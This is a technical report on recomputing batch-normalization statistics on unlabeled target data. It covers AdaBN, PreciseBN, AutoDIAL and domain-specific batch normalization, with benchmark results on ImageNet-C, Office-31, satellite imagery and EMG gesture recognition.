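# Recomputing batch-normalization statistics on unlabeled target data

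## What batch normalization stores and what can be recomputed

Batch normalization is a standard layer in convolutional image networks that rescales the signals inside the network so that each has a mean near zero and a variance near one. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from the current batch of images. At prediction time, it uses values stored from the training data, which fit poorly when the new images come from another camera or hospital, or were taken in worse weather. Recomputing these values on the new images takes little computation, needs no labels and doesn't change the learned weights. Researchers have studied this idea since AdaBN was introduced in 2016, and have found large gains on some kinds of changed data and small gains or losses on others.

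In this report, the *source* is the data a network was trained on, and the *target* is the unlabeled data it must make predictions on. *Stored statistics* are the means and variances kept from training, and *target statistics* are the same quantities computed on target data. *Recalibration* means replacing stored statistics with target statistics, or blending the two, without changing any learned weights.

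### The formula and its two modes

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, with one number, or activation, for each position. In a channel that detects vertical edges, for example, activations are high where the image has a vertical edge. A batch is a group of images that the network processes together.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the layer to speed up training. It turns each activation $x$ of a channel into

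$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and the offset $\beta$ are the affine parameters, which the network learns along with its other weights. The layer includes them because forcing a channel to mean zero and variance one might remove something the network needs. If $\gamma$ equaled the channel's standard deviation and $\beta$ equaled its mean, the layer would undo the normalization.

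In a convolutional layer, batch normalization computes each channel's mean and variance over all images in the batch and all positions in the grid. A batch of 32 images with a 7 × 7 grid therefore gives 1,568 values per channel. These provide less information than 1,568 independent values would, because neighbouring positions in an image tend to resemble each other.

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch. The output for one image then depends on which other images happen to share its batch, and Ioffe and Szegedy found that this randomness helped the network generalize. At prediction time they wanted the output "to depend only on the input, deterministically", so the layer switches to its stored statistics. With these fixed, the whole layer reduces to a straight line for each channel:

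$$y = ax + b, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad b = \beta - a\mu$$

Recalibration changes only $a$ and $b$. Within a single layer, it can rescale and shift a channel's activations, but it cannot change their order.

### Where the stored values come from

Gradient descent, the procedure that fits the weights, plays no part in the stored statistics. Most software libraries keep an exponential moving average instead. After each training batch the layer updates its stored mean by

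$$\mu_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + \alpha\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

and does the same for the variance. In the deep-learning library PyTorch, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, the stored mean starts at 0, the stored variance at 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 by default. The latest 22 batches then carry about 90 percent of the weight. Libraries disagree about the name of this setting. PyTorch uses "momentum" for the share of the new value, while in Keras' *BatchNormalization layer*, the equivalent in another library, momentum is the share of the old one. The Keras documentation also warns that the layer will normalize properly at prediction time only if its training data had statistics similar to those of the new data.

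A moving average can be inaccurate even when source and target match, because the weights change after every batch and the average includes activations from earlier versions of the network. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, measured the effect on ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection in large batches of 8,192 images. After 30 of 100 passes over the data, the network misclassified 52.8 percent of validation images with the moving average and 39.4 percent with more exact statistics. By the end of training, the error rates were 24.0 and 23.7 percent, respectively.

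Wu and Johnson call the exact procedure PreciseBN, though it is close to what Ioffe and Szegedy had originally described. It freezes the network, runs a number of batches through it, records each batch's mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ at every normalization layer, and combines them:

$$\mu = \mathrm{avg}(\mu_B), \qquad \sigma^2 = \mathrm{avg}(\mu_B^2+\sigma_B^2) - \mathrm{avg}(\mu_B)^2$$

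The variance formula includes the spread between batches as well as the spread within them. Two equally large batches with means of 1 and 3 and a variance of 3 each have a combined mean of 2 and a combined variance of 4, whereas averaging the variances would give 3. Ioffe and Szegedy averaged the variances and multiplied the result by $m/(m-1)$ to correct for batches of $m$ values. Both estimates are right on average for independent samples, and Wu and Johnson found little practical difference between them.

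Between 1,000 and 10,000 images were enough for stable results. The pass needs no labels or gradients, because the data only travel forward through the network. It does not require training images either. Ioffe and Szegedy saw this at the outset and closed their paper with a plan to test whether a network could generalize to new data "with just a recomputation of the population means and variances".

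During the recomputation pass, each layer normalizes with the statistics of the current batch, so a poor estimate in an early layer distorts the inputs to later layers and therefore their recomputed statistics. Wu and Johnson tested the effect of batch size on a network whose layers had normalized only two images at a time during training. The error was 34.4 percent when they recomputed with batches of two and 32.0 percent with batches of 100 or more. An exact method finishes each layer before starting the next, but its computation grows with the square of the network's depth, and large batches make it unnecessary in practice.

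In *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) studied how such errors accumulate. They measured the distance between a layer's stored statistics and those the trained network produces on test data. In a 20-layer network for handwritten digits, that distance tended to grow with depth and was larger when the training set was smaller. With 32 training images, the network's test error was 73.02 percent, compared with 57.73 percent for a version without batch normalization. This is a toy experiment, and 32 images is an extreme case, but it gives a reason to expect that a mismatch at the input will spread to later layers.

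The two papers disagree on whether exact statistics are better than the moving average when there is no shift. Huang and colleagues state that recomputing on the training set usually generalizes worse. Wu and Johnson found that it lowered error, from 23.7 to 23.5 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 35.5 to 32.0 percent for the network that had normalized images in pairs. The choice seems to matter little for a fully trained network with a reasonable batch size. In a test more relevant to recalibration, Wu and Johnson recomputed the statistics on the validation images that the network was about to classify. These differed from the training images mainly in lacking the random crops and distortions used in training. Error rose from 23.4 to 23.8 percent, so recomputation can do a little harm when there is little shift to correct.

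Practitioners also recompute statistics when the model has changed but the data have not. They do this after averaging weights from different points in training, after quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, and after pruning, which deletes weights. PyTorch's *swa utils* includes a function that updates the statistics after weight averaging. For pruning, *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) reports that recomputing on unlabeled training data reduced a network-intrusion detector's drop in macro-F1, an accuracy score averaged over classes, from 0.271 to 0.039.

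### One channel worked through

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1. On the target data its mean is 2 and its variance 4. Set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0, ignore $\epsilon$, and take an activation of 4:

| Statistics in use | Calculation | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|
| Stored (mean 0, variance 1) | (4 − 0) / 1 | 4 |
| Target (mean 2, variance 4) | (4 − 2) / 2 | 1 |

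The activation is four standard deviations above the mean when normalized with the stored statistics, a value the next layer would rarely have received in training. Using the target statistics reduces this to one standard deviation, a common value.

Now suppose the shift came from a new camera, which doubled every activation in this channel and added 2. The old camera would have produced an activation of 1 for the same scene, and recalibration recovers exactly that value.

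The stored statistics distort ordinary activations too. Many networks follow normalization with a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. If the activations follow a bell curve, the ReLU leaves half of them nonzero on source data, but about 84 percent on target data normalized with the stored statistics. The next layer's weights were therefore trained on a channel that was zero much more often than it is on the target data.

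All of this assumes that the camera caused the high activations. If the target images instead contain more of whatever the channel detects, the high activations are correct and recalibration removes real information. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the mean and variance alone are not enough to tell them apart.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Statisticians have names for the two situations. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ for probabilities in the source and the target. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, define covariate shift by two conditions:

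$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)$$

The inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. Examples include an X-ray machine from another maker and dirt building up on the lens of a factory camera. That the relation stays the same is an assumption about the deployment, and unlabeled data cannot confirm it.

"Covariate shift" is easy to confuse with "internal covariate shift", Ioffe and Szegedy's term for the drift in a layer's inputs *during training* as the weights below it change. They proposed that batch normalization speeds up learning by reducing this drift. Recalibration does not depend on whether they were right, since it concerns a difference between two datasets after training has ended.

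Under label shift, the classes occur with different frequencies in the target, while the images within each class look the same as before:

$$p_s(y) \neq p_t(y), \qquad p_s(x \mid y) = p_t(x \mid y)$$

Label shift also moves a channel's mean. Suppose a channel averages 3 on pictures of dogs and 0 on everything else. If dogs make up 10 percent of the source, the stored mean is 0.3. If they make up half of the target, the target mean is 1.5, even though the pictures within each class look the same as before. Recalibration then subtracts 1.5 instead of the 0.3 the network was trained with, which weakens the dog signal passed to later layers. A real deployment may well combine both shifts, such as a new hospital with a different scanner and sicker patients, and the target statistics will reflect both.

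### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Much of the evidence on recalibration comes from a single benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying synthetic damage to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. There are 15 test corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
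- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Four more corruptions are used for tuning. Networks may train on ordinary ImageNet images but should not train on the test corruptions.

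Some corruptions are harder than others: fog often hides an object, while a change in brightness seldom does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that the network misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the mean corruption error is

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

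expressed as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and a worse network can exceed that, as the small SqueezeNet does with 104.4. ResNet-50 scores 76.7. This is not an error rate. The same network classifies 39.2 percent of ImageNet-C images correctly, as Schneider and colleagues report, so its plain error is close to 61 percent, against 23.9 percent on clean images. The average also hides a wide range: measured against AlexNet's errors, ResNet-50 scores 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted-glass blur.

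ImageNet-C suits recalibration unusually well. Every corrupted copy contains the same 50,000 images, so there is no label shift. Each copy also supplies thousands of images with one corruption at one severity, far more than are needed to estimate a mean and a variance. The benchmark's usual protocol leaves these images unused for recalibration because the network must classify each image on its own. Schneider and colleagues argued that this is too strict for a car that drives through the same storm for an hour, and they proposed a separate score for networks that may first adapt to unlabeled images. With adaptation, ResNet-50's mCE falls from 76.7 to 62.2.

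## Statistics from the whole target set (AdaBN, 2016)

Ioffe and Szegedy ended their 2015 paper with a plan to test recalibration on new data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) ran such a test in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation* and named the method adaptive batch normalization, or AdaBN. AdaBN computes statistics over all the target images before the network makes any predictions. Most other methods for adapting deep networks to unlabeled data added layers or training objectives, but AdaBN needs no further training and has no settings to tune.

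### The hypothesis and the pilot experiment

Li and colleagues proposed that a network stores information about the labels in its weights and information about the domain (the collection or device the images came from) in its normalization statistics. If that is right, replacing only the statistics can adapt the network to a new domain.

Li and colleagues began with a pilot experiment on Inception-BN, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. They fed it batches of 64 images from two collections with the same classes: Caltech-256, a research dataset, and Bing image search results. For each batch, they joined the means and variances of all channels in one layer into a single list. A linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from this list whether the batch came from Caltech-256 or Bing. When they plotted the lists in two dimensions, the two collections formed separate clusters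 for both a shallow layer and a deep one. They concluded that adapting only the network's output layer would not be enough.

The pilot shows that the statistics contain information about the domain, but not that they contain little information about the labels, which the hypothesis also requires. Label shift illustrates that the statistics also depend on which classes are in the batch. The pilot also doesn't show that the weights are free of domain knowledge. If most boats in the source photographs are on water, the network may learn to use water as evidence for a boat, and new statistics would not remove that association.

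Two collections are also easy to separate by their batch statistics. Averaging over 64 images cancels much of the variation between individual pictures, so even a slight difference in typical background or brightness becomes detectable. Such a difference does not necessarily cause wrong predictions.

### The algorithm

AdaBN starts from a network trained on labeled source data and has three steps:

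1. Pass all target images through the network and collect the activations that enter each normalization layer.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of each channel over these activations.
3. Predict the label of each target image, with $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ in place of the stored values in every normalization layer.

Storing every activation would take a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues used an online algorithm that updates the estimates as data arrive. Touko, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition*, give the formulas for one such algorithm, Welford's method. After the $k$-th activation $x_k$, it computes

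$$\mu_k=\mu_{k-1}+\frac{x_k-\mu_{k-1}}{k}, \qquad S_k=S_{k-1}+(x_k-\mu_{k-1})(x_k-\mu_k), \qquad \sigma_k^2=\frac{S_k}{k}$$

where $S$ is the running sum of squared deviations from the mean and starts at 0. For the activations 1, 3 and 5, the mean goes from 1 to 2 to 3, and $S$ goes from 0 to 2 to 8. The final variance is 8/3, the same as if all three values had been stored. Unlike the exponential moving average that libraries use during training, this method gives every activation the same weight.

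Li and colleagues also considered whether shifting and rescaling channels could correct a complicated difference between domains. They noted that AdaBN makes these changes at many layers. Each layer's weights mix the corrected channels, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU follows, so the combined effect on the output is nonlinear. This makes AdaBN more flexible than a single correction at the input, but matching means and variances may still not produce the correction a new domain needs.

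### Why AdaBN ignores correlations between channels

CORAL (Sun et al., 2016) also matches source and target statistics, but it includes the correlations between features. It whitens the source features at the network's last layer, which removes the correlations among them, and then gives them the correlations found in the target.

Suppose one channel responds to wheels and another to windows, and their correlation is 0.2 in the source and 0.8 in the target. AdaBN can correct both channels' means and variances, but the correlation stays at 0.8 because shifting and rescaling a channel cannot change it. CORAL also matches the correlation.

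Li and colleagues gave two reasons for treating channels independently. Whitening them jointly requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how every pair of channels varies together, and this inverse doesn't exist when there are fewer samples than channels. If each channel has one value per image, a batch of 64 images is too small for a layer of 1,024 channels. Inverting a large matrix at every layer would also take a lot of computation.

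The first reason applies to a single batch, but AdaBN can use the whole target set, and in convolutional layers each image supplies many values per channel. Even so, a covariance matrix takes far more data to estimate well than per-channel means and variances do. For 1,024 channels, AdaBN estimates 2,048 numbers, while the covariance matrix alone has 524,800 distinct entries.

### Results on photographs

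Li and colleagues first tested AdaBN on Office-31, a collection of 4,652 images in 31 classes. Its three domains are product pictures from Amazon and photographs taken with a digital SLR camera and with a webcam. They fine-tuned Inception-BN on one domain and measured its accuracy on another, in percent:

| Source → target | Stored statistics | AdaBN | CORAL | AdaBN + CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
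| Amazon → webcam | 70.3 | 74.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| SLR → webcam | 94.3 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Webcam → SLR | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Amazon → SLR | 70.5 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 72.7 |
| SLR → Amazon | 60.1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 57.9 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 60.5 |
| Average | 75.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 77.2 |

Most of AdaBN's average gain of 1.2 points comes from the two pairs with Amazon as the source. Accuracy fell slightly in both pairs with Amazon as the target, and it fell from 60.2 to 59.3 percent when Li and colleagues trained on the SLR and webcam images together and tested on Amazon. These losses are small, and the table reports no variation between training runs, but accuracy fell in all three cases. AdaBN's 0.4-point advantage over CORAL is also too small to establish which method is better.

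Li and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on this benchmark. However, several of the competing methods started from the older AlexNet, and Li and colleagues advised readers to compare improvements over each baseline. By that measure, DAN, a method that trains the network to make source and target features more alike, did better than AdaBN, raising AlexNet's average from 70.1 to 72.9 percent. AdaBN's advantage was that it achieved part of such a gain without more training.

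The second test used the two collections from the pilot, with 30,607 images from Caltech-256 and 121,730 from Bing. AdaBN raised average accuracy from 49.9 to 51.7 percent. Nearly all of the gain came when the network was trained on Bing and tested on Caltech-256, where accuracy rose from 64.6 to 68.1 percent. In the other direction, it rose only from 35.1 to 35.2 percent.

The result for Bing weakens the inference from the pilot. The statistics of the two collections were almost perfectly separable, yet replacing one set of statistics with the other barely changed accuracy. Li and colleagues suggested that Bing's images were too noisy and diverse for a network trained on the cleaner Caltech-256. Some Bing labels are also wrong, because search results include pictures that don't match the query, and changing the statistics can't correct those labels.

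### Why satellite images gained more

AdaBN's largest gains came on a practical task, finding clouds in satellite images. Li and colleagues trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on 635 images from the GF2 satellite and tested it on 324 images from GF1 and 113 from Tianhui. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

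| Target satellite | Stored statistics (mIoU, %) | AdaBN (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| GF1 | 38.95 | 64.50 |
| Tianhui | 14.54 | 29.66 |

A likely explanation is that a change of sensor affects all images in a similar way. Li and colleagues noted that the satellites differed in resolution, texture, color and range of pixel values. If one sensor produces brighter or lower-contrast images, recomputing the means and variances can undo much of the shift. A new photograph collection may instead contain different backgrounds, viewpoints and styles of object. These differences change what is in the picture, so applying the same correction to every image cannot reverse them.

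Accuracy on the satellite images also had more room to improve. Office-31's SLR camera and webcam are different sensors, but a network trained on images from one already classified at least 94 percent of the other's images correctly. AdaBN could add little there, so it can produce a large gain only when a change of sensor greatly reduces accuracy.

The satellite experiment has no comparison with other adaptation methods and no score on held-out GF2 images, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance AdaBN recovered. On Tianhui, the score doubled but remained low. The 25-point gain on GF1 is in mIoU, so it is not directly comparable with the gains on photographs, which are in classification accuracy.

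### The remaining distance, and how many images are enough

To check whether AdaBN brought the domains closer together, Li and colleagues measured the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence between source and target activations. This is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For two bell curves with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ and variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$, it equals

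$$D=\frac{\sigma_s^2+(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\frac{\sigma_t^2+(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_s^2}-1$$

The averages over channels were:

| Transfer and layer | Before AdaBN | After AdaBN |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon → webcam, shallow | 0.0716 | 0.0227 |
| Amazon → webcam, deep | 0.0614 | 0.0134 |
| Amazon → SLR, shallow | 0.2307 | 0.0266 |
| Amazon → SLR, deep | 0.0502 | 0.0140 |

When the variances are equal, $D$ is the square of the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. The largest value in the table, 0.2307, would then correspond to a distance of about half a standard deviation, and 0.0266 to about a sixth.

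The decrease in divergence, which Li and colleagues took as further evidence for their method, is close to automatic because the formula contains only means and variances, which AdaBN adjusts. The formula does not measure whether dogs in the target now resemble dogs in the source. In the shallow layer, the divergence fell much more for the SLR camera than for the webcam, yet accuracy improved less for the SLR camera (2.6 points) than for the webcam (3.9 points).

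The AdaBN paper also tested how many target images the method needs. It computed the statistics from random subsets and measured accuracy on the whole target set, for the transfers from Amazon to webcam and from Bing to Caltech-256. In both cases, statistics from a single batch of 64 images gave higher accuracy than the stored statistics. From Bing to Caltech-256, the results were very stable by 100 batches. Random selection matters because it gives the batch roughly the same mix of classes as the full set, whereas the first 64 images from a real camera could all show the same thing.

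### Vibration, muscle and motion signals

Researchers soon applied AdaBN to sensor data, where a machine or a person often produces the same classes of signal under different conditions. *A New Deep Learning Model for Fault Diagnosis* (2017) describes a convolutional network that recognizes ten conditions of a bearing from its vibrations. The network trained on recordings from one motor load and classified recordings from another. AdaBN raised average accuracy across six combinations of loads from 90.0 to 95.9 percent.

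The gains were larger with strong artificial noise. For a network trained on the original recordings and tested with noise about 2.5 times as powerful as the signal, AdaBN raised accuracy from 51.75 to 92.56 percent. With noise at a tenth of the signal's power, it raised accuracy only from 99.81 to 99.93 percent. As with the satellites, the disturbance affected all target data in a similar way, and AdaBN helped more when the disturbance had reduced accuracy more.

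The bearing study also gives the hypothesis some direct support. In a plot of the last hidden layer, recordings from two motor loads formed different clusters before adaptation, but the faults did not overlap. After AdaBN, the clusters from the two loads coincided. Apparently the network had kept the information needed to distinguish the faults, but the classifier's boundaries were in the wrong place. However, each condition had the same number of test recordings, and real data may be unbalanced, according to the study. In a working factory, most recordings would come from healthy bearings.

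*Surface EMG-Based Inter-Session Gesture Recognition Enhanced by Deep Domain Adaptation* (Du, Jin and colleagues, 2017) applied AdaBN to electrical signals from forearm muscles. These signals change whenever a person removes and reattaches the electrodes, because the electrodes' position and contact with the skin vary. On a dataset of five people making 27 finger gestures, AdaBN raised accuracy from 62.5 to 82.0 percent for a network trained on four sessions and tested on a fifth.

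These figures come from a majority vote over a whole gesture. For single instants of the signal, accuracy rose from 29.3 to 35.2 percent. Some of the improvement may come from training, since Du and colleagues filled each training batch with data from only one session. But that cannot explain the improvement in another experiment, where the network trained on a single session and accuracy on eight gestures rose from 47.9 to 63.0 percent.

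About ten seconds of data were enough for the full benefit on the 27-gesture dataset. Du and colleagues then tested what happens when some gestures are missing from the data used to compute the statistics. They used a variant of AdaBN that handles several sessions in one training batch:

| Gestures used for the target statistics | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (stored statistics) | 62.7 |
| 5 of 27 | 73.2 |
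| 13 of 27 | 81.4 |
| All 27 | 82.3 |

This tests the hypothesis better than the pilot did, because the session stays the same while the mix of classes changes. Using five gestures instead of 27 lost about half of the gain, which suggests that the statistics reflect more than the session. But even a badly unbalanced sample worked much better than the stored statistics, and 13 gestures gave almost the full benefit. Du and colleagues tried only one random selection of each size, so the losses could differ for other gestures.

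Mazankiewicz, Böhm and Bergés encountered a similar problem with phone accelerometers in *Incremental Real-Time Personalization in Human Activity Recognition Using Domain Adaptive Batch Normalization* (2020). Their network recognized walking, jogging, climbing stairs, sitting and standing in 44 people, and it updated its statistics after every two-second window of data. Accuracy rose by a median of 4 percent, and by up to 14 percent for some people. Each person did one activity at a time, for about three minutes, so the statistics could adjust to jogging instead of to the person. Mazankiewicz and colleagues reported results with an update rate of 0.0009 per window for this original order and 0.01 for shuffled windows. The slower rate averages over roughly 1,100 windows, more than the 885 in a person's entire recording, so no single activity can dominate the estimate.

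### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Later studies of body signals use the name AdaBN for several procedures. *Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces* (2025), a study of brain-signal decoding, computes the statistics from a new user's earlier unlabeled recordings or, when none exist, updates them slowly after each window. *EDAPT* (2025), also on brain signals, computes them afresh from each trial alone. For muscle signals, Touko and colleagues blend the stored statistics with a running estimate and give the target more weight as data accumulate. Their self-supervised models, which include a method that also updates some network weights, reach 82 percent accuracy across sessions.

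Recalibration can also fail completely on this kind of data. In *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, Odeyemi and Zhang (2026) tested their network on data from ten people, recorded on a different day from the training data. The network applies the same convolutional filters to each electrode separately, then combines the results with a transformer, which learns how its inputs relate to one another. When they recomputed the statistics throughout the convolutional part, the network predicted the same gesture every time.

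Odeyemi and Zhang blame the mixing of different electrodes in each batch, which produces statistics that describe none of them well. This may not be the full explanation, since the network also used the same filters for all electrodes during training. They got better results with a simpler correction, which left the normalization layers alone and matched only the means and variances of the final combined features to those of the training session. Macro-F1 rose from 0.688 to 0.717, with an improvement for all ten people.

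## Separate normalization layers for each domain during training (2017–2019 and after)

AdaBN does not change a network's weights after training on the source. If unlabeled target images are available during training, the weights can adjust to both domains, and training can include a label-free loss on the predictions for target images. From 2017 on, several groups used these options together with separate normalization statistics for each domain. Their methods go beyond recalibration because they change the learned weights. They also need the source data during adaptation and another round of training for each new target.

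### One domain per batch

The simplest version requires no new layer. If each training batch contains images from only one domain, batch normalization computes separate statistics for the source and the target. Suppose a channel averages 0 on the source and 2 on the target. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1, so after subtraction the source averages −1 and the target averages 1. With separate batches, both average 0, and the next layer trains on activations without this difference in means.

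In *Universal Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2020) put source and target images in separate batches, for use with targets that may lack some of the source's classes or contain new ones. They wanted only a weak alignment, since forcing the two sets of features to match completely can pair images of different classes. For example, in one group of transfers, where the target had only 10 of the source's 31 classes, average accuracy fell from 75.9 to 42.2 percent with DANN, a method that trains features until a second network cannot tell the domains apart. Their method raised accuracy from 75.9 to 84.7 percent, but it also adds two training losses, so the result does not measure what the separate batches contributed.

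When source and target data are trained in separate batches, a standard batch-normalization layer still keeps a single moving average across both. At prediction time, it normalizes with this blend, which the network never used during training. AutoDIAL and domain-specific batch normalization avoid this mismatch by storing separate statistics for each domain.

### AutoDIAL: a learned mixture of statistics

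In AdaBN, the target images use target statistics at every layer. Carlucci, Porzi and colleagues (2017), in *AutoDIAL*, replaced this fixed rule with a number that each layer learns. Let $m_s$ and $v_s$ be a channel's mean and variance over the source images in a batch, and $m_t$ and $v_t$ the same over the target images. With a target weight $w$ between 0.5 and 1, the layer normalizes target activations with

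$$\mu = w\,m_t + (1-w)\,m_s$$

$$\sigma^2 = w\,v_t + (1-w)\,v_s + w(1-w)(m_t-m_s)^2$$

For source activations, the weights $w$ and $1-w$ are swapped. At $w=1$, each domain uses only its own statistics. At $w=0.5$, both domains use the same mixture, so the layer does not align them.

In the camera example from the first section, the source activations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the target activations have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The same scene produces an activation of 1 with the old camera and 4 with the new one.

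| Target weight $w$ | Old camera, normalized | New camera, normalized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only full separation removes the difference between the two cameras. A smaller $w$ keeps part of it, which is useful if the difference comes from image content rather than the cameras.

Gradient descent adjusts $w$ together with the network's other weights. The training loss has two parts:

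$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i^s) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{c} p(c \mid x_j^t)\log p(c \mid x_j^t)$$

The first part of the training loss is the usual classification loss on $n$ labeled source images. The second is the entropy of the predictions on $m$ target images, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Entropy is low when the network gives nearly all the probability to one class. With two classes, it is 0.69 for an even split and 0.33 for a 90/10 split. Minimizing entropy moves the boundaries between classes away from the target images, which helps if the images of each class form a cluster.

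The entropy loss falls as predictions become more confident, whether or not they are right. When Carlucci and colleagues added it to AlexNet without the new layers, accuracy fell sharply on the two Office-31 transfers to Amazon, but adding it with the new layers always improved accuracy. A plausible reason is that pushing target images further into a class helps only if they already lie near the correct one.

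On Office-31 with Inception-BN, AutoDIAL reached an average accuracy of 82.2 percent, compared with 76.7 percent for AdaBN. It also improved the transfers to Amazon, where AdaBN had done slight harm, by 4.5 points with the SLR camera as the source and by 6.3 points with the webcam. The two methods differed again on 40 classes shared by Caltech-256 and ImageNet:

| Source → target | Stored statistics | AdaBN | AutoDIAL |
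|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 → ImageNet | 82.1 | 82.2 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet → Caltech-256 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 90.5 |

AdaBN barely helped here, so the target images evidently contained information that the means and variances alone did not supply. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from mixing the statistics, since AutoDIAL also trains on target images and adds the entropy loss. In a more specific comparison on AlexNet, the learned values of $w$ gave higher accuracy than $w=1$ in all but one of the Office-31 settings.

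The learned values of $w$ were closer to 1 in lower layers and smaller near the classifier. This pattern was stronger in AlexNet than in Inception-BN, and the values settled after a few training steps. Carlucci and colleagues took this to mean that lower layers need more adaptation. However, they put the new layers only after AlexNet's last three layers, and in Inception-BN they fixed $w$ at 0.5 throughout the first three blocks. The results therefore cover only the middle and upper parts of these networks and don't show how much adaptation the earliest layers need.

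AutoDIAL's weights are fixed after training, so it can compute the statistics once and store them. Its prediction for a target image then does not depend on the other images in the batch.

### Domain-specific batch normalization

Chang, You and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Specific Batch Normalization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, separated the domains completely and included the affine parameters. Each normalization layer has one branch for the source and one for the target. For an activation $x$ from domain $d$, the layer computes

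$$y = \gamma_d\,\frac{x-\mu_d}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_d$$

The two branches keep separate moving averages, and the two domains share all the other weights. The second branch adds only four numbers per channel. Target images go through the target branch during training and prediction.

The statistics can be computed without labels, but $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$ are learned parameters, and learning them requires a training objective on the target data. Chang and colleagues provided one in two stages.

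In the first stage, they took an existing adaptation method, replaced its normalization layers with two-branch layers, and trained it as usual. They then used the trained network's predictions on target images as pseudo-labels in place of the missing labels. They tried two adaptation methods, MSTN and CPUA. MSTN aligns features in the same way as DANN and also pulls the average features of each class together across domains. CPUA is simpler and aligns only the predicted class probabilities, with more weight on rare classes.

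The second stage trains a network on both domains with ordinary classification losses, using true labels for the source and pseudo-labels for the target. The pseudo-labels change as training proceeds. If $F_1$ gives the class scores of the first-stage network and $F_2$ those of the network now in training, the pseudo-label of a target image $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\,\big[(1-\lambda)F_1(x)_c + \lambda F_2(x)_c\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1$$

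where $p$ runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training, and this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in AutoDIAL. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. For most of the second stage, then, the network learns from its own predictions, which can correct early mistakes but can also reinforce them.

The main test was VisDA-C, with 152,409 synthetic images as the source and 55,400 real ones as the target, in 12 classes. A ResNet-101 with no adaptation reached 52.4 percent accuracy, averaged over the classes. With adaptation, the results were:

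| Version | Starting from MSTN (%) | Starting from CPUA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method with shared layers | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Separate layers, first stage only | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| Separate layers, both stages | 80.2 | 76.2 |

Repeating the second stage three more times brought the MSTN version's average accuracy to 82.7 percent. Results differed widely between classes. Starting from MSTN, accuracy on knives rose from 16.6 to 75.1 percent. Starting from CPUA, it rose from 18.7 to 37.9 percent in the first stage but fell to 20.6 percent in the second, possibly because the network reinforced its own mistakes.

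Gains on Office-31 were small. With ResNet-50, both methods rose from about 86.5 to 88.3 percent. The advantage of separate layers was larger when Chang and colleagues used webcam and SLR images together as the source for Amazon. With a branch for each of the three domains, accuracy was 75.6 percent, compared with 69.9 percent for shared layers. Merging the two sources into one domain narrowed the gap, with 73.2 percent for separate layers and 71.3 percent for shared layers.

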